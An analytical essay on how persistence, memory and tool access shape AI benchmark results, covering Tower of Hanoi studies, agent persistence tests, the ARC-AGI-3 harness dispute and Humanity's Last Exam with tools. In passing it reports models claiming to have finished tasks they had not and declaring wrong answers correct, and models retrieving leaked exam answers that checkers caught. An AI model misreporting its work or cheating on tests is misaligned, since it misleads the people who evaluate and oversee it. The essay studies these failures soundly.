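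They then let the models without extended reasoning make one move at a time through a tool. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each turn, and the model could see its whole history. This should have prevented many slips and removed much of the work of keeping track, but the models' performance collapsed on smaller towers than before. The models tended to return to earlier positions and often repeated what they had done there. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar when two copies of Gemini took turns. The pair began to struggle at four disks, and in most trials they went back and forth without breaking a rule or solving the puzzle.

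The formula has no term for a run in which the model neither quits nor makes an illegal move, but goes in circles until something outside the model ends the run. A results table might list this failure as a lack of budget, though a larger budget would probably only lead to more circling.

### Whether every failure was a refusal

Goedecke uses the Apple experiment as his main example of how capability depends on more than intelligence. He says that in every Hanoi failure, the model saw that the solution would take hundreds of steps and refused to try. He adds that the same models could write the program or work correctly through any smaller part of the solution, so "the problem wasn't intelligence, it was persistence".

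The claim about *all* failures is wrong. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. A model that gets that far before making an illegal move has tried to solve the puzzle. They also print a River Crossing transcript in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a complete answer for two pairs, breaks the rule on the third of five moves, and declares the solution correct. Goedecke discusses a different puzzle, but the transcript shows how confidently a model can finish a wrong answer.

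These results also don't show how common refusals were. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so they may have excluded outright refusals without counting them. Their graphs give the position of the first wrong move, but not the share of lists that were correct as far as they went but unfinished. A tester would need that share to estimate *q*.

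The rerun with instalments is evidence against Goedecke's other claim, that the models could manage any smaller part, although it used a different model. The claim could still be nearly true, because a model that gets almost every short stretch right can fail on almost every long task, as the formula predicts for slips.

But the slips don't fit the formula neatly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. If it had slipped about once in 45 moves, as the eight-disk results roughly suggest, it would have failed about half of them. It sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. So its accuracy per move varied unevenly with the size of the tower.

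Some of the wrong moves may have come from a lack of persistence, the same reluctance that Goedecke describes. The models wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles, and a model that prepares less carefully may slip sooner. The reduced reasoning is the best support for his view in the Apple data, but the models could equally have written less because they had no useful way to continue. I don't think the published results can show which explanation is right.

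### Testing execution on its own

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment, which gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs, so that it only has to carry out the plan. The task is deliberately dull. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

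Nearly all the models tested, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, got the first step right almost every time. Without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had fallen below 50% accuracy by the fifteenth turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge or planning. The harness supplied every turn and the models only had to give the new total, so they had little opportunity to stop early, and the test isolates slips about as well as any test is likely to.

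If the chance of a correct step stays constant at *p*, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s* is about:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693. An improvement that would hardly show on a test of single questions can therefore make a model useful for jobs ten times as long. This is one reason to be careful about inferring a large gain in intelligence from a longer time horizon.

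Sinha and colleagues found that *p*, the accuracy on each turn, fell as the run went on. To find out whether this was because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes, they rewrote the history to include a chosen proportion of wrong totals and measured accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, very large models did almost perfectly. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did, even though each turn was marked only on whether it updated the previous total correctly. Using a larger model didn't fix this, but reasoning before each answer did, at least in the Qwen3 models they tested, whose accuracy stayed stable even when every total in the history was wrong.

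This matters because the formula assumes that steps are independent. If one slip makes the next more likely, two models with the same accuracy at the start can have very different chances of finishing.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer while staying right at least 80% of the time. The models were from 2025, so the differences between their results are more useful than the results themselves.

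| Model | Steps in one answer at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If all the failures were independent slips, GPT-5 would be right on about 99.99% of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 99.81%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy would produce the eighteenfold gap in length. But some of the gap could come from persistence, because a model can take shortcuts or stop early in a single long answer, which the turn-by-turn version mostly prevents. Sinha and colleagues also note that a model could in theory add the numbers in any order, and that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long work in realistic settings.

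### Effort and test scores in people

IQ tests have a similar problem, since someone may score low because they didn't try. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) pooled experiments that randomly offered some people a reward for doing well. Across 2,008 participants, the rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The effect was larger for people who started with lower scores.

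In a second study, observers watched short videos of 251 boys taking an intelligence test and rated how hard each boy tried. The boys' scores predicted how they did later in life, but the prediction weakened once the researchers adjusted for effort, especially for outcomes outside education. This suggests that IQ scores partly measure a willingness to work at IQ tests, and that this willingness is useful elsewhere too.

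In *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way*, Bates and Gignac (2022) disputed the size of the effect. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,201 adults in total. None found a statistically significant benefit from payment, but the combined results suggested a gain of about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points. People who reported trying harder did score higher. Bates and Gignac think this is partly because people who find a test easy, or expect to do well, are more willing to try hard.

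Both results may hold for the people studied. Many of the earlier experiments were done with children, while adult volunteers may already be trying about as hard as they can, which would leave little room for a reward to increase their effort.

The second paper's point about cause and effect applies to the Apple experiment. Models wrote less on the puzzles they failed, but that doesn't show that writing less caused the failures. To test this, an experimenter has to vary the effort and see whether the score changes. An experimenter can do this with people by offering them money, and more directly with an agent by not letting it stop.

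### Refusing to let an agent stop

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies "quantitative goal persistence", meaning whether an agent keeps working until an outside check confirms that it has completed a required number of different, valid items. In the main test, an agent searches a software project's files and must submit 10, 25, 50 or 100 items of a given kind. The individual items are fairly easy, so an agent is more likely to fail by losing track of the task than by being unable to do the work.

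The checker records several kinds of failure that a pass/fail score would not show. An agent may stop before it reaches the target, claim to have finished when it has not, or keep resubmitting the same items until it runs out of steps.

Cai and colleagues ran the same models with three versions of the harness. The standard version let the agent stop at any point. The second blocked the agent from finishing or asking the user a question before the count was complete. The third also kept a record of progress, removed duplicate submissions and redirected repeated searches to pages the agent had not yet seen. The results below come from one of the two agent programs they used, with one run on each of 36 tasks.

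| Model | Standard | Blocks early stops | Also tracks progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |

Blocking early stops comes closest here to setting *q* to zero. It raised GPT-5.4's successes from 11 to 17 but did little for the other two. With the second agent program, GPT-4.1 mini completed two fewer tasks when it could not stop. For most of these systems, stopping early was a small part of the problem.

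Tracking progress made a much larger difference. Under the standard harness, 88% of GPT-4.1 mini's submissions were duplicates, so it kept working but made little progress. Once the harness kept count, the gap between the smallest model and GPT-5.4 disappeared. Much of GPT-5.4's advantage under the standard harness came from remembering which items it had already submitted, but a tester who saw only those results could easily conclude that it was far better at finding them.

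The harness did part of the task in the third column, so those results aren't a purer measure of the models. Still, the comparison shows how much of an apparent failure to persist can be a failure to keep track. Cai and colleagues also tried two general-purpose memory systems, which brought GPT-5.4 up to 72.2% but left GPT-4.1 mini below 6%.

In a second set of tasks, agents had to make small corrections to data and have each one checked. No agent completed any of these tasks under the standard harness, and blocking early stops didn't help. A harness that tracked the backlog raised the success rate to 50% for GPT-4.1 mini, 29% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for GPT-5.4, the reverse of the expected order. Each model had only 24 tasks, so I wouldn't rely much on the ranking.

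Commercial products had some of the same problems. Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) completed many of the searches for 50 items, but only three of nine searches for 100 items in each condition. Adding a checklist to the prompt did not improve the results. The tests used three software projects, and the products contain hidden instructions and memory features that the researchers could not control.

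### Carrying on for too long

Persistence means continuing productively, and an agent that carries on regardless can do worse than one that gives up. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required two facts, along with a search tool that the researchers could secretly break. When broken, the tool returned off-topic text. Each agent had eight actions, including giving its answer. In some runs the tool recovered after one, two or three failures, so abandoning it at the first bad result wasn't a good policy either.

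When the researchers asked on a separate copy of the conversation whether a result was useful, the models whose judgments they recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. The agents kept searching anyway, and after five useless results in a row, five of the seven gave an answer on at most 7% of questions.

Many could have done better by stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right, using its training or information it had already gathered. The forced stop raised its success rate from 50.1% to 59.8% across all conditions, including those in which the tool worked or recovered.

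An evaluator could easily mistake a low score here for ignorance or a shortage of steps. On many of those questions, the agent had the answer and had correctly judged that the search was failing, but it didn't use that judgment to decide when to stop. Cai and colleagues improved scores by preventing agents from finishing too soon, while Zhang and colleagues improved them by making agents finish sooner. A harness with a single stopping rule for all tasks would therefore raise scores on one test and lower them on the other.

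Instructions in the prompt did not reliably replace the forced stop. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that they could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B stopped too early. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any genuine result 55% of the time. Writing the five-result rule into the prompt worked only partly for some models and not at all for others.

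Telling the smaller models how many actions they had got them to answer, but usually on the last action available. With double the budget, they answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. When a source was broken, they made about twice as many tool calls but got no more questions right.

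## Memory: what the system can carry forward

GPT-4.1 mini caught up with GPT-5.4 on Cai and colleagues' file-search tasks once the harness recorded what each agent had already submitted. People use the word "memory" for several different things that affect what a system can still use from earlier in a run.

### Ways to remember and forget

Suppose a model is playing a puzzle game over many turns. On turn 3 it presses a key, sees a block slide until it hits a wall, and concludes that blocks never stop in open space. By turn 60 it may have lost that conclusion.

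A large context window doesn't help if the harness leaves the model's earlier conclusion out of the text it sends. Many models write private reasoning before each visible reply. With retained reasoning, the harness keeps this text in the history for later turns. If the harness drops it, on turn 4 the model can see which key it pressed and what happened, but has to work out the rule about blocks again.

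A model can also keep notes, either in its visible replies or in a file. These notes survive when the harness drops private reasoning, but they contain only what the model identified as worth recording at the time.

Once the history exceeds the context window, a compaction summary may omit the rule about blocks. Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages first, so anything from turn 3 is lost early.

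All of this normally disappears when the run ends. Information about sliding blocks will be available to the model next week only if the harness saves and reloads it, or if someone trains the network on it.

### The games and the scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, provides the clearest evidence of how much these arrangements matter. It consists of small video games that test whether a player can explore, work out how a game behaves, identify the goal and plan how to reach it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

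Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing happens until the player acts. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The designers also avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on general knowledge. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets the early levels will struggle.

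ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two people finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and reserves another 55 for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical person takes *h* actions to finish a level and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is:

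S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The typical person is roughly the median of those who finished the level. If that person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises a system that tries everything until something works. The official test stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the AI in the first example would stop at 50 and score zero. The lowest score for a finished level is therefore about 4%.

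The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. The paper's text gives 115% as the highest score for a level, but its formula allows 1.15², or about 132%. Either way, a second cap keeps the score for the whole game from exceeding 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that finishes only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games.

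Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can do any amount of reasoning before each move without lowering its score, although the extra tokens cost money.

### Keeping the reasoning

Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and uses 160 replays and reasoning traces to examine how the two models played. That analysis led OpenAI to study a newer model's attempts. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the official test even though it had beaten a full-length Pokémon game.

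OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the model at first "didn't appear too bright". It thought for a long time before each action and made little progress. The researchers then noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game before each action.

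The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square, the history holds about 42 pictures. A typical person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of one of the public games. If a model played equally well, the harness would delete the model's first moves on that level before it finished, and would have deleted the tutorial long before.

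OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and using compaction instead of deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. Because it could build on what it had already worked out, it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

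For comparison, OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%. The average is this low, even though the scale is based on human play, because squaring lowers people's scores too and unfinished levels count as zero. Someone who takes 40% more actions than the baseline gets only 51% for the level.

The experiment is good evidence that the harness had been limiting the model's performance. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because OpenAI gives no separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI also has an interest in a higher score, and it used public games, which ARC Prize doesn't accept for official results because developers may have trained or tuned their systems on them. That exposure matters less here than usual because the same model played the same games both times, so it should have helped both runs.

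Comparisons with other companies' models are much less reliable. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a score of 30.16%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's 38.3% as a better result. But Claude Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games instead of the public ones, with a different harness and at high instead of maximum reasoning effort. It is also unclear which set is harder, because the 2026 paper calls the public games "materially easier" and ARC Prize's testing policy says they are harder.

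### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward notes they choose to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra preserve private reasoning between requests and compact long histories.

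ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
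| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and cost less at every setting. On games solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer total tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster (these figures also include public games). A model that has to rediscover the rules on every turn uses tokens and time to repeat the same reasoning.

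These results also answer the main doubts about OpenAI's July experiment, because an outside organisation ran the tests on games that OpenAI couldn't download. The model was different, but the effect was in the same direction and larger in percentage points. Since the trained network was the same under both harnesses, the results strongly support the idea that a score can change a great deal while the model's intelligence stays the same.

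ARC Prize, like OpenAI, changed both kinds of memory at once, so it is still unclear which one made the difference. In the bottom row, where the setting is "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had nothing to retain, and most of the rise at this setting must have come from compaction or from some other difference in how the harnesses handle the history. That doesn't settle what happened at higher settings, where there was plenty of private reasoning to lose.

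The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean very little, because all six are close to the maximum and ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. Astra's scores of 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort are not good evidence that it plays better at high effort.

### Why no reasoning beat a little reasoning

Under the Standard harness, Astra's score rises steadily from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With no reasoning, it scored 35.2%, about twice its low-effort score, though that setting should have scored lowest.

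One possible explanation is that the harness carries visible replies forward but not private reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, the model may reason in its replies, which it can then read on the next turn. At low effort, it may reason briefly in private and reply with only a move, which leaves it almost nothing to build on. More effort could eventually make up for this, because the model would be better at working out the game from scratch or would write better notes.

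This is an inference, not a reason ARC Prize gives, but an earlier problem with the test makes it plausible. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, returned only an action, without thinking out loud in their replies. The original prompt told models that their "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", but some apparently didn't act on this. ARC Prize changed the prompt to say explicitly that context would carry forward. The change may not have worked equally well at every effort setting.

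Chance could also explain the gap, because each score comes from a single run. But 17.7 points is equivalent to nearly ten complete games out of 55, which is a lot to attribute to chance. Astra may also be unusually good at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can complete half of tasks that take a person somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. That could help explain why it does well with no reasoning, but not why a little reasoning would make it worse.

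The memory explanation is easy to check by using ARC Prize's published replays to compare how much Astra wrote in its visible replies at the two settings. A better test would rerun low effort and have the harness copy the private reasoning into the notes. If the explanation is right, the score should rise sharply.

### What a fair test should let a model remember

ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, which supplies all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to keep. Using the same interface for everyone also makes it easier to compare companies. ARC Prize's underlying worry is that people will build software specifically to beat the test, so that the score reflects their intelligence instead of the model's.

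OpenAI thinks tests should match the way people use its models. It trains them to reason privately before they act, and keeps that reasoning in the history both in training and in products such as ChatGPT and Codex. In OpenAI's view, a harness that discards the reasoning puts the model in a situation it will rarely face in practice. OpenAI adds that this was not the first time it had traced a surprisingly low score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

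The two positions are closer than they look. According to The Decoder, Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told critics that general settings are acceptable if every customer can use them, but harnesses custom-made for the benchmark are not. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses.

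Testing models through the same interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Part of the dispute in July was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's models already had. If so, the common interface took more away from OpenAI's model than from Anthropic's.

The comparison with people favours OpenAI. ARC Prize likens its official test to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time, with no preparation and no tools, but that person can remember what she was thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad and relied on their memories, whereas a model on the Standard harness has a scratch pad but loses its private reasoning after each move. Most people would find the games much harder under those conditions, but they would not be any less intelligent.

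There are still good reasons to keep the Standard harness. Choosing what to write down is a real skill, and Astra seems to be very good at it. Its notes used a compact code it invented. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving parts of a puzzle in the right order, and others recorded coordinates and which way the player was facing. ARC Prize also can't see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so outsiders have only a partial view of how the model reached its answers. Finally, scores with the Provider Adapter are so close to 100% that they can't distinguish Astra from a better model.

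The Provider Adapter is probably the better choice for measuring how well a model solves unfamiliar problems, because a low score on the Standard harness could mean either that the model reasons badly or that it takes poor notes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each summary made during compaction can omit details, such as why an attempted repair failed. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has only about a 59% chance of surviving five. In Codex, OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes when the context window fills up, so that it doesn't have to compress the same history repeatedly. This feature depends on the same skill as the Standard harness, although the notes in Codex don't have to make up for discarded reasoning.

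### Memory that outlasts the run

Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of whether it could learn a job over several months. The benchmark rewards remembering things within a game, and most of the games take a person only a few minutes.

The test battery in *A Definition of AGI* gives ten points for long-term memory, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Four of the points are for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of things and three for remembering them exactly. A colleague could answer the example questions without much trouble. They include naming someone the AI met yesterday, summarising the end of a draft novel it read the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week.

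Hendrycks and colleagues call large context windows a "capability contortion" because they can hide a model's lack of long-term memory. If a programmer pastes an entire project into the window every morning, the model will seem to remember it. They argue that relying on the window is slow and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and won't scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated context. They add that search tools can also hide the lack of a lasting record of the system's own experience. Real long-term memory, they suggest, might use something like a small add-on that keeps adjusting the network's weights in response to new experiences.

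The natural objection is that it shouldn't matter where a memory is stored. If a system saves what it learns to a file and reliably uses the file next week, it remembers. Every such system will score zero on a test that rules out outside storage, no matter how well it works. Expense is also a weak reason to say that a method isn't memory, because the method can become cheap without otherwise changing.

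The objection is right about the system, which is what most users care about. A company that wants an AI to remember its accounting rules has no reason to prefer adjusted weights to a text file. The objection is less convincing about the model, because the file can be deleted or given to another model, and the first model then keeps nothing it learned.

Some of the tests also require more than a file can easily provide. One requires the AI to apply a person's preferences and corrections consistently over time, without a reminder. Suppose an accountant tells an AI on Monday never to round figures in a tax report. A system with a searchable file could probably repeat the instruction on Friday if she asked about it. But if she just asks for a new report, the system has to recognise that the instruction might be relevant before it will look it up. A person who has learned the rule simply stops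 rounding. If a system with a file does the same, week after week, there is little reason to call its memory an illusion.

### Testing whether a system learns from earlier runs

Most agent tests start each task with no memory of earlier ones, which keeps the results independent but hides any learning across tasks. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 likewise carries notes forward only within a game. The human players had an advantage because they tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and could carry lessons, such as trying every key first, from one game to the next.

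Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system for ARC-AGI-3 that stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays. An earlier version played two Pokémon games, starting with no memories and no purpose-built tools. Such a system can improve without changes to the trained network, because it stores what it learns in the harness.

To find out how much a system like this has learned, a tester needs to compare it with a copy whose store is empty, using both tasks the system has seen before and new tasks of the same kind. Suppose the copy solves 40% of the tasks, and the experienced system solves 90% of those it has seen but only 43% of the new ones. The experienced system has remembered a lot of answers but learned very little about how to solve the tasks. If it solves 80% of the new ones, it has learned something useful. With only a single score from the experienced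 system, the tester couldn't tell these two cases apart, or tell either from a system that was good at the tasks from the start.

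## Tool use: help from tools, practice and human design

Tools can raise a score as much as memory can, and for as many reasons. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions about company accounts on its own, and 80% when the harness gives it tools. The extra 20 points could come from four sources, and the phrase "better with tools" would cover any of them.

A calculator may have done sums that the model gets wrong by itself. A tester can check this by removing the calculator and seeing which answers change.

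A search engine may have found the companies' published reports, or even the answers to the test. Blocking search but keeping the calculator would show whether this happened.

Some of the gain may come from fluency with the tool, if the developer trained the model on this particular spreadsheet program. A tester can measure this by substituting a program that does the same job but has unfamiliar commands. If the score falls, the model was relying partly on practice.

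The harness may also contain human expertise. If an accountant wrote the prompt and included a checklist of common tricks, some of the score is due to the accountant. The checklist will probably help less with questions she didn't have in mind, so testing on unseen tasks would expose its effect.

These tests can interfere with one another. For example, a model that can run code on a computer with internet access can use that code to download web pages, so blocking the search tool may not block search.

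### The same questions with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. According to a summary on a web page of the same name, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a difference of about 200 questions.

The tools included web search, a way to open pages, and code execution. The harness also compacted the history every 50,000 tokens and allowed up to 3 million tokens in total. The gap shows that the combination helped, but not whether the model gained more from looking things up, calculating or having room to work for longer. Two further runs, one with only search and one with only code, would help to separate these effects. The score without tools also doesn't measure only reasoning, because some questions may depend on an obscure fact that the model may not have learned in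 training.

With search, the model may also find the answers online. Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 check every transcript for signs that the model had retrieved leaked answers, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic (2026) also improved its cheating detection for Opus 4.6's own results, found three more cases, and lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. The corrected score may still include cases that the detection missed.

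Tools can help some models much more than others. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* repeats DeepSeek's own figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them. Mythos Preview leads it by 14.1 points without tools but by only 4.7 with them. The gap may narrow because tools make up for knowledge that DeepSeek's model lacks. But DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools in detail and may have taken different precautions against leaked answers, so some of the narrowing could come from differences in set-up.

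A score with tools is hard to interpret on its own. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) quotes 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 9.5 points above Mythos Preview, but the newer model might know more, reason better or just search better.

### A game log and the code to search it

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed experiment on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It started with ordinary coding agents, Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's, which could run Python, save files and see the current board on each turn. The PRO-LONG harness adds a log file containing every action and every board so far. The log can run to 320,000 lines, but the model can write code to find the parts it needs instead of reading the whole file.

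The researchers then took tools away from GPT-5.5 to see which ones mattered.

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| All the tools, but no log | 24.0% |
| The log, with file reading only | 23.1% |
| The log, with file reading and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, with file reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| The log and all the tools | 41.2% |

The log without code did about as well as code without the log, and the two together did far better. Dividing the 41.2 points between memory and tools therefore makes little sense, because whichever the tester adds last will appear to contribute 17 or 18 points.

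Python helped the models search the log and plan. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a small simulation and used it to check every position reachable in one move, then in two moves, and so on until it found a way through. Some of these routes were more than 50 actions long. The model scored 100% on this game in all five runs. Without the log it averaged 34.2%, even though it still had Python.

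When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG, the model wrote four programs for a maze game with guards. One found routes, another handled combat, and a third predicted where patrols would move. The fourth compared the predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that these results describe the model and its tools together.

Removing Python would lower scores in games like these, but attributing the scores to the tool would be misleading. A calculator has arithmetic built in, but Astra had to write its own program for predicting patrols. To do that, it first had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, which is a good example of intelligence in the working sense. The computer then ran a long search that Astra might have got wrong by itself, much as a short program can list the moves for the Tower of Hanoi.

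Fox and colleagues also came close to testing an equivalent tool. In one version of the agent without a log, the harness put the current board in the prompt. In another, the model had to call a tool to see it. The version with the tool scored 3 points higher at the normal context size, but lower when the harness compacted the history sooner. The differences are small, and they ran the smaller context sizes only once. Both ways of getting the board were probably easy for the model, so the result is weak evidence about tool fluency. A proper test would use a tool that works equally well but looks nothing like those in training.

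The log also helped in NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. Each agent played five times in a row, and PRO-LONG kept its log from one attempt to the next. Scores were based on how likely a person who got that far would be to win. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five attempts averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. All five attempts started from the same random seed, which determines how the game generates its dungeon, so some of the gain may have come from remembering a particular dungeon instead of learning to play better.

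### Strategies that people build into a harness

The most extreme example of human help is a harness that ARC Prize itself released. It scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made, which requires no understanding.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this task-specific overfitting, meaning that someone built the system with knowledge of the same games it will be tested on. Testers can detect it immediately by using unseen games. Domain-specific overfitting is harder to detect because the designers prepare the system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, perhaps by including strategies that suit most of them, and this preparation may also help on new games of the same kind. Testers have to use a different kind of task to detect it.

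ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The effect varied widely between games. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

Once it had the harness, the model read the TR87 board and sent valid moves very well, which shows that it was capable of both. ARC Prize also concludes that success with these harnesses on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The two examples don't quite support this, because neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with, and the Duke harness succeeded on TR87 but failed on BP35. This unreliability is still a good reason not to treat a high score on a few games as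 a measure of general ability.

Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, later made progress on BP35. With PRO-LONG and up to 2,000 actions per game, it averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games, counting the better result where it had played a game twice. Since no game can score above 100%, it must have scored at least 35% on BP35. A model with a harness could therefore do better than Opus 4.6's zero. However, Fable 5 came out after the games became public and may have had some exposure to them in training.

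PRO-LONG's prompt is only about 30 lines long, but it contains some human knowledge of the games. Its hints are that a rise in the score means the player has cleared a level, that most games have a step limit or timer, and that it may help to look for shapes that could be the player, walls or goals. ARC Prize originally told models little more than that they were playing a game and should try to win. The agent without a log got the same hints as PRO-LONG, so they don't explain the 17-point difference between the two. They could help explain why both did much better than models on the official test, although the official games are also different.

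More human guidance doesn't always help. WorldModeler, a rival harness, has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the agent to build and keep updating a simulation of each game. With GPT-5.5, it scored 45.1% in one attempt at each game, compared with PRO-LONG's average of 41.2%. It also used 5.8 times as many tokens as PRO-LONG. PRO-LONG's margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the extra instructions may have added very little to the score.

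Results from a competition on hidden games support this. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three leading entries at the end of June, all of which used fairly small models. The winning team, Tufa Labs, let its model write and run Python, and reported that tools the team had made by hand lowered the score. The third-placed entry was built to propose and compare several moves, but its best run used none of these features. Its author also found that results on the public games did not predict results on the hidden ones well. The competitors reported these findings themselves, but they have little reason to understate the value of something they built.

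### When the harness moves inside the product

ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up "behind the model API layer", meaning inside the service that a developer sells as its model. This happened with step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first got from models by changing the prompt. OpenAI later built the idea into o1, and people came to think of written reasoning as something the model does.

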